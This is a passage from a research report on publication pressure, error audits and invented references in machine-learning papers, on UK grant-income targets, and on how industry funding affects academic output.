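Researchers could test this with existing data. CSRankings uses fractional counting, so it can supply an adjusted rate for professors, and conference records could do the same for students. The timing of any increase would be a clue to its cause. If output per person in AI stayed flat until about 2023 and then rose steeply, new tools would be a more likely explanation than quantity targets, which AI researchers had already faced for decades. The targets might still explain why researchers used the time they saved to write more papers instead of better ones.

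## Errors, irreproducible results and mass-produced papers in machine learning

Publication counts don't measure whether papers are correct. That requires checking the papers themselves, which machine learning researchers have done since at least 2018. They have found many errors, and the number per paper seems to be rising. It is much harder to tell whether pressure to publish is responsible.

### Audits from 2018 to 2023

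In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four bad habits in the field's papers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what produced an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and using technical words loosely. For instance, researchers might credit a new design for a gain that came from trying many more settings. Lipton and Steinhardt read papers but didn't rerun any experiments, and they chose examples rather than drawing a random sample, so they couldn't estimate how common the habits were. They suggested several possible causes, including the field's rapid growth, a shortage of reviewers, and incentives that favour short-term success over scholarship.

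In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce the results of 18 neural-network methods for recommending things like films and products, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Six of those seven performed worse than simple older methods, such as suggesting what similar users had liked, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

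In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. They found that researchers had compared new methods running on newer, stronger networks with old methods running on weaker ones. Some had also used the test images to decide when to stop training. When they gave every method the same network and amount of tuning, the improvements reported over years of research turned out to be marginal.

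*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews that found data leakage in research applying machine learning to other fields. Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into the training data and inflates the score. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies in which complex models had seemed far better than older statistical methods at predicting civil wars, and found that the advantage vanished once they removed the leaks.

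The unfair comparisons that Ferrari Dacrema and Musgrave found are machine learning's version of false positives. But each team chose an area it already had doubts about, so the failure rates don't describe the whole field.

### Recent checks of scores and benchmarks

Some later audits need neither code nor data. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites Fazekas and Kovács, who checked whether the numbers within each of 100 highly cited papers on medical image analysis were consistent and found problems in about 30%. Accuracy, for example, is a weighted average of the success rates on sick and healthy patients, so a paper that reports 80% for one group, 85% for the other and 90% overall must contain a mistake.

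In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only about 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models were each scored with independent random error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the models' true level. A doctoral student who reports only the best of several runs of an experiment inflates the result in the same way.

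### A machine check of 2,500 papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used software to cover far more papers than a human team could. They drew 200 published papers a year from ICLR (2018 to 2025), 100 a year from NeurIPS (2021 to 2025), and 400 in total from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year round.

Their system used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to list objective mistakes in each paper, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. A second pass with GPT-5 removed false alarms and marked mistakes that might change a result or mislead an ordinary reader. Both passes ignored novelty, experimental design and writing style.

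The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. More than half of the mistakes were mathematical. About 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers had at least one potentially serious mistake. The average number of mistakes per paper rose over time at all three venues.

| Venue | Mistakes per paper, start of period | Mistakes per paper, 2025 | Increase |
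|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 55% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 27% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 10% |

Most of the mistakes were small, such as a paper that gave 500 training steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others were more serious. One paper misapplied probability theory in a way that invalidated three of its four main theoretical results, and a human checker constructed a counterexample to a theorem in another.

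To measure how often the system was right, Bianchi and colleagues selected 60 papers in which it had flagged a potentially serious mistake, and checked all 316 mistakes it had reported in them. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from software misreading the PDF, for example by losing a square root sign. The checkers had built the system themselves and could see its reasoning, which may have made them more inclined to agree. They also found severity hard to judge. They rated 86 of the confirmed mistakes serious and the system rated 76 serious, but only 62 were on both lists.

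To measure how much the system missed, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of its own papers. The system caught 60% of them. If this rate and the system's 83.2% precision held for all papers, the true average at NeurIPS in 2025 would be 5.9 × 0.832 / 0.6, or about eight mistakes per paper.

Even that may be too low. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a test of a different AI reviewer on genuine errors in withdrawn papers. In computer science, the reviewer found about 35% of the errors by a lenient standard and 16% to 17% by a strict one. It did much better on a benchmark of artificial contradictions, partly because their stylistic traces make them easier to spot. The mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues planted may also have been easier to spot than real ones.

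### Why the count might have risen

A constant rate of false alarms and misses would not affect the trend. The trend could be an artefact only if the system found a larger share of the mistakes in newer papers, or raised more false alarms on them. For example, catching 45% of mistakes in papers from 2021 and 70% in those from 2025 would by itself produce a 55% rise. Bianchi and colleagues did not report accuracy by year, so their data can't rule this out, but the change in accuracy would have to be large.

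A more obvious explanation is that the files got longer. NeurIPS required authors to put their appendices in the main PDF only from 2024, so some earlier files had less material that could contain mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues therefore reran the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper, the maximum length of the main text. The average number of mistakes still rose, as did the share of papers with a potentially serious one, so the appendices probably don't explain the whole increase. The format change may still account for part of the headline figure, because the count rose by only about 3% a year at ICLR, which has generally had appendices in the main file, against nearly 12% at NeurIPS. Longer papers may also hide some errors, since the reviewer tested in *Beyond Imitation* caught a smaller share of the errors in them.

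Ten pages in 2025 may also contain more material than ten pages did in 2021. If authors get one equation in twenty wrong, a paper with 40 equations will average two mistakes and a paper with 60 will average three, though nobody has become more careless. The right measure would be mistakes per equation, table or claim, but Bianchi and colleagues did not calculate it. There is only indirect evidence on how dense the papers are. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), the average NeurIPS reference list grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022 but then got slightly shorter, so bibliographies, at least, were not growing while mistakes increased.

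*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) reports that growth in the number of people publishing accounts for nearly all the growth in computer science papers, whether measured by preprints, ICLR submissions or entries in the bibliographic database DBLP. If newcomers make more mistakes than experienced researchers, their arrival would raise the average error rate even if each person worked as carefully as before. That would be a problem of training and supervision, which changing promotion rules might do little to fix.

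Bianchi and colleagues suspect that authors make mistakes as they race to meet deadlines, and that overloaded reviewers miss them. TMLR has no submission deadline, so its papers should contain fewer mistakes if the last-minute rush causes most of them. In 2025 they averaged 5.5 mistakes, between ICLR's 5.2 and NeurIPS's 5.9. This is some evidence against deadlines being the main cause, but the comparison is imperfect because journal papers can differ from conference papers in length and subject, and some TMLR papers may be conference rejections.

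### Less readable abstracts and more hype

Pressure to stand out might show in how researchers describe their work. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) counted 139 promotional terms, such as "novel", "innovative" and "outstanding", in the abstracts of 17 million papers from 23 fields, published between 2000 and 2024. Use of these terms grew in every field and sped up from 2023. Computer science has overtaken business and now uses them more than any other field.

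They measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher means easier:

score = 206.835 − 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 1.015 × (words per sentence)

Between 2020 and 2024 the readability score for computer science fell by more than 25%, compared with an average of just over 18% across the fields. Small changes in wording can produce a drop of this size. An abstract that scored 20 would drop to 15 if its sentences were each five words longer, or if it used one extra syllable in every 17 words.

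Abstracts with the most words typical of AI-written text scored about 30% higher for hype than those with the fewest, and 25% to 50% lower for readability. AI tools may have caused this difference, or people who like grand language may be quicker to use the tools. Hype was rising and readability falling long before 2023, so the tools can at most have accelerated these trends.

This is weak evidence that AI researchers exaggerate more. The dataset consists of records tagged as journal articles, but AI researchers publish mostly at conferences. The list of promotional terms includes "robust", "efficient" and "significant", which have ordinary technical meanings in machine learning and statistics. A claim is inflated if it goes beyond the evidence, and the abstract alone doesn't show whether it does.

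### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are easier to judge, because readers can check whether a cited paper exists. Language models often produce plausible ones that pair real researchers' names with made-up titles. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the models made up between 14% and 95% of them.

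Xu and colleagues then checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. Their software searched bibliographic databases and then the web for each title, and flagged the 2,530 references for which it found no title at least 90% similar. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed 739, so about 70% of the flags were false alarms.

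Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, used a similar method on every paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, in 2024 and 2025. Both teams probably undercount invented references, because Xu and colleagues compared only titles, while Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned those conferences or arXiv, a preprint repository. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses GPTZero's data on NeurIPS 2025 papers. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found 100 invented references in 53 papers, though Fortune (2026) reported "hundreds".

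| Audit | Papers checked | Share of papers with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, AI and security conferences | 56,381 | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues, language-processing conferences | 17,842 | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, NeurIPS | 4,841 | 1.1% in 2025 |

The audits use different definitions, so their figures are not comparable, but both teams with several years of data found a sharp rise in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a similar rise on a smaller scale in computing education, where invented references at SIGCSE TS, the field's main conference, increased from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

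Audit software can also fail badly. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) describes a second audit of 50 survey papers about AI, after a first version had extracted no references from 16 of them. The second audit found 13 fabricated references in four papers. Nine of the 13 were in three papers that the first version had failed to read.

A false reference doesn't prove that an author used AI. Xu and colleagues found false references in nearly 1% of papers in years before ChatGPT existed. Sixteen papers cited a well-known method under the same wrong title, which probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website that hosts many conferences' reviews. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, where anyone could copy it. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of researchers admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

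Conference organisers disagree about how seriously to treat faulty references. Sakai and colleagues oppose penalties, arguing that reviewers accepted these papers for their substance and that authors can correct the references. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, asks whether conferences should retract such papers.

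The answer should depend on whether a false reference is a sign of other faults. Sakai and colleagues found a hint that it is. In 2025, their software flagged possible false references in 24% to 30% of the submissions that authors made public during review, but in only 18% of published papers. Reviewers seldom check references, so they probably rejected the flagged papers for other weaknesses. But fewer than a fifth of authors made their submissions public in the main review rounds, and most flags are false alarms. A better test, which no one seems to have done, would be to run Bianchi and colleagues' checker on the 53 NeurIPS papers and on 53 similar papers without false references.

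### Collusion rings

Some researchers have raised their number of acceptances by corrupting the review. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman, who had helped to run several large AI conferences, described how they do it in *Communications of the ACM*. Reviewers at these conferences "bid" for the papers they feel qualified to assess, knowing only titles and abstracts. A collusion ring works as follows:

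1. Members submit papers and secretly tell one another the titles.
2. They hide their connections and bid for one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts.
3. Those who get the papers write glowing reviews, and may lobby the area chairs privately.
4. If they discover the names of honest reviewers whom they think they can influence, they sometimes send them threatening emails.

Conferences limit how many papers they accept, so each accepted paper can push out somebody else's work. Littman pointed to low acceptance rates, the randomness of reviewing, and countries that tie pay and promotion to the number of papers at listed conferences. The last of these is the most direct link between a quantity target and misconduct in AI, though it rests on Littman's account of cases whose details the organisers kept confidential. Littman also worried about junior researchers whom senior colleagues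 had drawn into misconduct, and wrote after the death of a young computer architecture researcher who may have been under such pressure.

Nobody knows how many collusion rings exist, and they are difficult to detect. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* tested existing fraud-detection algorithms on realistic bidding data. Simulated colluders could get assigned to review up to 30% of one another's papers without being detected.

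### Survey and position papers written by software

Authors can also mass-produce papers without cheating the reviewers. Survey papers are easy to produce because they summarise other people's research and need no experiments. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, collected 10,063 computer science preprints from 2020 to 2024 with words like "survey" or "review" in the title. The number per year grew quickly, as did their scores from an AI-text detector and the number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these people want to collect citations or fill out a CV.

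Their evidence on quality is weaker. They compared the reference lists of ten surveys on one topic and found that any two had 60% to 70% of their references in common. They take this overlap as a possible sign that the same software wrote the surveys, but good surveys of a narrow topic would also cite the same important papers, and the paper includes no comparison with surveys from before 2022. The paper openly argues for a policy. arXiv has since introduced penalties for authors who post unchecked AI text.

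NeurIPS (2026) has better data from its track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track's 2026 rules allowed AI for copy-editing but not for writing. The organisers ran the submissions through Pangram, a detector that splits a paper into passages of about 300 words and flags those containing AI-generated text. It flagged every passage in 273 of 969 submissions (28%), up from 8% the year before. None of 159 papers from another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, had half or more of its passages flagged.

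A flagged passage may be only partly AI-written, so the organisers repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of submissions with at least 90% of their passages flagged fell from 43% to 13%. The organisers rejected 178 submissions and asked for evidence of how another 123 had been written. They rejected some submissions with slightly lower scores when an author had sent in several solo papers, which they treated as a reason for suspicion.

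In the NeurIPS datasets and evaluations track, the share of papers in the 90% category grew from 0.8% in 2025 to 9.3% in 2026. Authors whose papers require experiments are therefore also relying on AI much more, but still far less than those whose papers need only an argument. These figures measure who wrote the text, and a paper written by AI may still be correct.

### Algoverse

In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Kevin Zhu, a recent Berkeley graduate, claimed 113 papers that year and that 89 of them would appear at NeurIPS, according to Landymore in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*. Zhu's company, Algoverse, charges school and college students $3,325 for a 12-week online course in AI research, during which they are expected to submit work to a conference. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor, called Zhu's papers a "disaster" and argued that Zhu "could not have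 possibly meaningfully contributed" to them. Zhu did not tell the newspaper whether AI had written any of them, but said his teams sometimes used language models for copy-editing and clarity.

Zhu later replied to critics on an online forum. He wrote that the fee pays for mentoring and computing power, and that the company offers scholarships and helps students with no access to a university laboratory. He agreed that weak venues are a problem for the whole field, but said his students' papers had to meet the same standard as everyone else's and were a "rounding error" in the total. He also called the article misleading.

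Algoverse (2025) announced in October that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students. That is about four students per paper, so the typical student gained one publication while Zhu gained dozens. If all 113 papers on his CV had four students and Zhu as authors, fractional counting would credit him with about 23, which is still far more than most professors publish.

Many Algoverse papers go to workshops, smaller meetings attached to NeurIPS that choose their own papers, usually after lighter review than in the main track. *If one program gives off feelings*, a forum post criticising the company, counts Zhu as a co-author on 10 of the 223 papers at one 2025 workshop, or 4.5%, which is a noticeable share of the reviewers' work. Nobody seems to have audited the papers, so Farid's judgement of their quality remains an expert's opinion. Zhu runs a business and isn't seeking tenure,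 and his students pay for a chance at the kind of credential that universities and employers count. A quantity target can therefore attract businesses as well as change how academics work.

### The comparison nobody has made

Audits measure the quality of papers but don't show why it changes. A rise in mistakes could come from pressure, inexperience, more complicated papers or new writing tools. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare error rates between authors under more and less pressure. No published study seems to have made this comparison for machine learning, whether by deadline, authors' output or career stage.

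In 2026, authors whose papers NeurIPS rejected had one day to resubmit them to ICLR. If the gap was longer in other years, researchers could check whether resubmitted papers contained fewer mistakes when authors had more time to fix them.

To study the effect of output, it would be better to compare the same author's papers from busy and quiet years than to compare people who submit one paper a year with people who submit ten, because prolific authors tend to have bigger groups and more experience. Comparing doctoral students with professors has a similar problem, because students have both less security and less practice. Following professors through the years before and after tenure would keep most of their experience constant while the pressure changed.

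A study comparing the number of mistakes in two groups of papers would be cheap. Bianchi and colleagues' results imply that the number of flagged mistakes has a standard deviation of about two per paper. A team would therefore need about 250 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a mistake per paper. The checker costs less than 50 cents a paper, so checking all 500 would cost under $250, plus the time people spend verifying a sample of the flagged mistakes.

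## Grant-income targets and industry partnerships

Universities and funders also set financial targets. A university may expect each academic to bring in a certain amount of outside funding, and a funder may expect applicants to find partners, often companies, that will pay part of the cost. Meeting or missing either target does not show how good a researcher's work is.

### Income targets at British universities

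Stefan Grimm, a professor of toxicology at Imperial College London, died by suicide in September 2014. He had been struggling to meet Imperial's grant-income target for professors, and critics blamed the target for his death. The magazine *Times Higher Education* then sent freedom of information requests to every UK university, asking whether it set such targets.

Times Higher Education's *Grant income targets set at one in six universities, THE poll suggests* (2015) reports replies from 93 universities. Eleven said that at least some of their departments set income goals for individual academics. Five more refused to answer because they considered the information commercially sensitive. The headline figure of one in six counts all five as having targets.

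The true number at the time may have been lower. Coe, Abertay University's director of communications, wrote in to say that Abertay, one of the eleven, set no individual targets. Plymouth and East Anglia said that they only "encouraged" staff to bring in the sums. Queen's University Belfast told Times Higher Education in March that it had no individual targets, but by July the magazine reported that it had introduced them for most academic posts.

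Three other articles give sums for particular universities: The Independent's *Warwick University places 20 jobs at risk*, and Times Higher Education's *Newcastle University staff express fears over new ‘targets’* (2015) and *Research income targets for Liverpool’s new academics ‘unfair’* (2026). The table also includes the Belfast figures. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation) is the UK's largest public research funder.

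| University | Who | Income expected | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick, medicine, 2014 | Professors, associate professors and readers | £90,000 a year, averaged over four years | Redundancy, with 20 people at risk |
| Warwick, life sciences, 2014 | Academic staff | £75,000 a year | Redundancy, with ten people leaving |
| Queen's Belfast, 2015 | Professors of biology | £150,000 a year | Pay awards and, ultimately, dismissal |
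| Newcastle, 2015 | Lecturers in the humanities and social sciences | £3,000 to £6,000 a year | Performance review |
| Liverpool, 2026 | One probationer in health and life sciences | Over £300,000 from charities or over £500,000 from UKRI | The job |

The Liverpool sums come from the academics' union. The union says that reviewers scored several of the probationer's proposals as internationally excellent or outstanding, and that the university refused to confirm the appointment only because none of them won funding. Liverpool replies that its criteria have not changed and that it never relies on a single metric, though it accepts that some disciplines expect people to win grants during probation.

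None of these cases comes from a computing department. Research costs differ so much between fields that targets for laboratory medicine are a poor guide to what an AI group would have to raise.

The University of Adelaide in Australia adopted a more flexible design in 2015. It set 12 teaching and research criteria, which varied by faculty and seniority, and academics chose four with their head of department. The yearly research criteria for a professor of medicine included three or four papers and two grants, one of them as chief applicant. Counting grants rather than their value puts people whose research is inexpensive at less of a disadvantage, and academics who rarely needed grants could choose other criteria.

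### A target that depends on luck

Academics have less control over whether they win a grant than over whether they write another paper. UKRI funds about one application in five. If each application had an independent 20% chance, an academic who submitted three would have a 49% chance of winning at least one grant, and would need to submit 11 to raise that above 90%. If equally able probationers each submitted three applications, about half would therefore miss a target of one grant.

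In March 2025 the UK's biology research council funded 70 of 404 applications (17%), although it considered the vast majority good enough to fund. UKRI made 3,567 awards in 2025–26, down from 7,606 two years earlier. Unless the average award has more than doubled in size, a fixed income target is now harder to reach, however good the applicant is.

Established professors' luck can even out over many years and several grants, as it can with conference papers, but a probationer has only a few years. The Liverpool union adds that senior academics who win no grants don't generally risk dismissal, so that risk falls mainly on probationers.

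Income is also a poor measure of what a grant does for a university's finances. According to *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026), a set of recommendations for funders, UK universities recovered 67% of the full cost of their research in 2023–24, down from 72% in 2016–17. At that average rate, an academic who brings in £150,000 does research that costs about £224,000, and the university has to cover the other £74,000. Some of that money goes on salaries and buildings that the university would pay for anyway, so the true loss is smaller.

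### Rules about partners and matched funding

Matched funding is money or resources that someone else must contribute before a funder pays. In Britain, that contributor can be the university. UKRI usually pays 80% of a project's full cost and the university pays the rest. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) reports that universities sometimes offer more, either because a scheme requires it or because applicants think it will make a bid look stronger. If a university adds £100,000 to a £1 million project, UKRI's share of the total falls from 80% to 73%.

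UKRI has said that it does not expect such contributions by default for funding calls that opened from 1 April 2025. Some people may still be unaware of this, since in November 2026 *Recovery of full economic costs* asked UKRI to apply the rule consistently across its research councils and to remind peer reviewers of it. It also asked charities to stop expecting universities to match their grants.

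Separate rules cover outside partners, and some apply directly to AI. In 2023 UKRI invited bids for centres for doctoral training, which each recruit about 50 doctoral students over several years. UKRI (2023) required general centres in engineering and the physical sciences to raise at least 20% of their students' costs from other sources. It set no minimum for AI centres because it recognised that their potential partners varied so much, but it "strongly expected" cash and support in kind. C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, advertised the AI call as worth up to £117 million.

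The support could come from the university, a company, a hospital or another public body, as cash, staff time, data or access to facilities. UKRI (2023) told applicants to the AI call that it would not favour companies over charities or public bodies. Universities had to promise to cover their partners' contributions if these fell through, at least enough to keep the centre viable. UKRI left intellectual property to the universities and their partners.

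Partners' influence depends on how a centre spreads their money. In a centre with 50 students, partners could meet the 20% rule by fully funding ten students or by paying a fifth of every student's costs. UKRI accepted either approach, but the first gives partners a stake in ten projects and the second in all 50.

Even without a minimum, applicants to the AI call had reason to look for partners, because they were competing for a limited budget and peer reviewers could compare the contributions in each bid. An open-ended expectation could push applicants further than a fixed 20% minimum would, since nobody knows how much is enough.

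### How money could weaken the work

Income targets and partner rules could lower research quality in at least four ways, and the evidence for each is uneven.

Grant-income targets may lead researchers to spend their time on applications. Jenny Pickerill, a geographer at Sheffield, told Times Higher Education about a target of £35,000 in grants in one year. Pickerill submitted 12 applications in a panic and met the target with several small grants, but published little and ended up with an "eclectic set of research projects". This is one person's experience, but researchers are likely to need many applications when success rates are low. AI tools may now save applicants time, but UKRI says the tools are contributing to a rise in applications, and it may ask universities to submit fewer.

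Researchers may also choose small, safe projects. As Newcastle introduced income targets, Bruce Baker, a historian and union officer there, predicted that staff would pursue short-term projects to meet them even if the research was mediocre. Boudreau and colleagues found that novel proposals received low scores, which would give applicants a motive to choose safer work.

Industry partners may influence research topics. Lee and Miozzo (2015), in *How does working on university-industry collaborative projects affect science and engineering doctorates*, surveyed science and engineering doctorate holders from one British university. They found some evidence that doctoral projects with industrial involvement were more likely to tackle firm-specific technical problems. This seems natural when a firm helps pay for the project, and it need not make the thesis worse.

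The evidence is strongest for limits on publishing. *Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity* (Hottenrott and Thorwarth, 2011) reviews surveys which found that firms usually ask for a clause allowing them to delay publication, and that many American university–industry research centres let firms delete information from reports. *Access to Research Inputs* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Pellens, 2014) found that scientists with industry funding were more likely to refuse other researchers' requests for results or materials, after adjusting for field, institution and personal characteristics. Such refusals make even correct results harder to reproduce.

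### British engineers and their industrial partners

Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and Lawson (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Collaboration*, measured how the number of papers academics publish changes with industry collaboration. They followed 3,991 academics in the engineering departments of 40 UK universities between 1986 and 2007. For each academic and year, they calculated what share of the previous five years' funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of engineering, came from grants with an industrial partner. EPSRC encouraged partners but did not require them.

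Firms prefer able academics, so a simple comparison would credit partnerships with work that those people would have done anyway. Banal-Estañol and colleagues therefore compared each academic with themselves over time. They also predicted how much each academic collaborated from two outside factors, the number of manufacturing firms near the university and the department's share of income from industry. In their main estimate, if s is the share of EPSRC money with an industrial partner and L = ln(1 + s), a lecturer with a grant and no patents publishes

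ln(1 + papers a year) = 0.670 + 0.925L − 1.710L².

This gives the following predictions:

| EPSRC money over the previous five years | Predicted papers a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Grants without industrial partners | 0.95 |
| 31% of the money with partners | 1.21 |
| 72% with partners | 0.95 |
| All of it with partners | 0.63 |

Academics publish the most papers when industry partners are involved in just under a third of their grant funding. Higher shares are associated with fewer papers, but academics publish less than colleagues whose funding involves no partners only when the share exceeds 72%. An academic with partners on every grant is predicted to publish barely more than one with no grants.

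The estimate of the peak is imprecise, moving from 31% to 17% when Banal-Estañol and colleagues used two years of funding instead of five. Their method also assumes that local firms and a department's industrial income affect a person's papers only through collaboration. This may not hold, because a department with plenty of industrial money may also have better equipment or heavier consulting duties. The general shape is more secure because it appeared in every version of the analysis and every group they compared, including academics below the rank of professor.

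They suggest several reasons for the decline at high levels of collaboration, including poorer ideas, divided attention, time spent on coordination, commercial topics and secrecy, but their data can't separate these. The share of funding with industry partners affected papers in applied journals and had no detectable effect on papers in basic science. This is some evidence against the fear that industry displaces basic research, though only about a quarter of these engineers' papers were basic. The study counts journal articles, so a fall in the count does not show that the remaining papers were worse.

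### German professors with company funding

Hottenrott and Thorwarth used a survey from 2000 that asked German professors in science and engineering what share of their 1999 budget came from industry, and then tracked what 678 of them published from 2000 to 2007. Each additional percentage point from industry was associated with 0.8% fewer papers and 1.3% fewer citations per paper.

This means that a professor whose industry share is ten percentage points higher publishes about 8% fewer papers, with 12% fewer citations per paper. The mathematics and computer science professors averaged 6.5 papers over those eight years, so for them the difference would be about half a paper. This estimate is rough at best, because the database covered journals and would have missed much of computer scientists' conference work.

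By contrast, each extra point from industry was associated with about 2.6% more citations to the same professors' patents, but no change in the number of patents. Part of the effect therefore looks like a shift from work that scientists use to work that inventors use.

Hottenrott and Thorwarth adjusted for what each professor had published from 1994 to 1999, which removes much of the difference in ability. The adjustment would not account for a change in plans, such as when a professor who is losing interest in academic publishing turns to industry for money. They also had funding data for only one year, and fewer than a quarter of the people surveyed responded.

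In the German study, the decline began with the first percentage point of industry funding, unlike in the British study. But the German figure is the share of a laboratory's budget that companies pay, while the British figure is the share of public grant money that involves a company partner. A doctoral centre or public grant with an industry partner is closer to the British case. *Fishing for Complementarities* (Hottenrott and Lawson, 2013) looked at public and industrial funding together and found that industry money reduces the gain in papers from public grants but does not eliminate it.

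Some earlier studies were more favourable. Hottenrott and Thorwarth describe work in Canada and at a Belgian university that found academics with industry money published more than their colleagues, though firms may have picked the most productive people. They also cite Behrens and Gray's 2001 study of American engineering students, which found that the source of a student's funding made little difference to research outcomes.

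### Companies and AI papers

Companies are far more involved in AI than they were in German laboratories. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, report that more than 45% of papers at academic AI conferences have an author from industry. This figure includes papers with no university author and rises when academics leave for companies, so the share of university research that depends on companies could be much smaller.

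*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 achieved high citation rates, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers were also more insular in their citations and cited newer work.

The higher citation rates are the best evidence in favour of partnerships in AI, but they don't show that company money makes a paper better. Companies may fund groups that are already well known, and they often work on popular topics where papers collect citations faster. Citing recent work may also reflect a fast-moving subfield. The insularity is more worrying, because a group that mostly reads work from its own circle may miss older or rival methods, and the audits by Ferrari Dacrema and Musgrave repeatedly found unfair comparisons with older methods.

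Miserocchi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Liang and others, which found that academic AI researchers were more likely than industry researchers to produce novel work but less likely to produce highly cited work. If this is right, a university group that works more like its industry partner might produce more useful but less novel work.

Partnerships can also benefit research. A hospital can supply scans for a diagnostic system, and a company can let researchers study a model that millions of people use. Banal-Estañol and colleagues note that academics also value industrial contacts as a source of ideas, equipment and money for students. Computing power is a particular attraction in AI because training a large model costs more than most academic grants provide.

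That attraction can also lead to dependence, because a group that runs its experiments on a company's machines needs the company's goodwill for the next project. A university without such a partner may be unable to repeat the work. UKRI's rules allowed doctoral centres to ask for a computing budget, which would reduce that dependence if it were large enough. The evidence that industry-funded scientists share less comes from science in general, and the citation figures for AI papers don't show whether companies restrict code, data or models.

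### Different research or worse research

Much of what people call damage to research is a change of topic. Suppose a group working on learning theory gets a hospital partner and starts building a system to read scans. Its new papers may be correct, reproducible and more useful than the old ones, but less novel. The field has lost some theory, and whether that matters depends on how many other groups are still working on it. Quality does fall if the hospital won't release the scans, because the results are harder to reproduce, or if a company deletes an unwelcome result, because readers get a misleading picture of the evidence.

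The British and German findings are at least as consistent with a change in research direction as with a fall in quality. One would expect professors who spend more time on industrial problems to produce fewer papers and more useful patents. The drop in citations per paper in Germany is stronger evidence of lower quality, but applied papers may attract fewer citations from other scientists even when the work is good.

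None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring a partner, in AI or any other field. The British engineers could apply without one, the German professors reported the income they had, and the AI study compares papers by who funded them. Researchers who look for a partner voluntarily usually have a reason to, but a requirement also affects those who would rather work alone, and they may have to accept a firm that adds little.

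The choice of partner seems to matter a great deal. Banal-Estañol and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that projects with industrial partners produced more papers than other projects only when the partners were highly productive. A strict rule requiring industry partners could therefore do more harm than the voluntary partnerships that researchers have studied, particularly in a subject with few suitable firms. An applicant who still needs a partner close to the deadline will probably accept the first company that agrees.

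## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

Researchers can explain, if they are candid, why they chose a safe topic or left out a failed experiment, which funding and publication records don't show. Several large surveys have asked them about the pressure to publish and about questionable research practices, which fall short of fraud but can make research look better than it is. The largest surveys cover all disciplines, while those closest to AI mostly ask about reviewing and workload.

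### The Dutch national survey

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity. A market research company emailed 63,778 researchers at 22 universities and university medical centres, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. Only eight of these institutions supported the survey and supplied staff addresses. Their response rate was 21%, and a reliable rate could not be calculated for the others.

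Gopalakrishna and colleagues asked respondents how often they had engaged in each of 11 questionable practices over the previous three years, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and counted 5 or more as frequent. By that standard, 51.3% frequently engaged in at least one. The most common was not submitting valid negative studies for publication, which 17.5% did frequently. Among natural scientists and engineers, the group closest to AI, 25% did.

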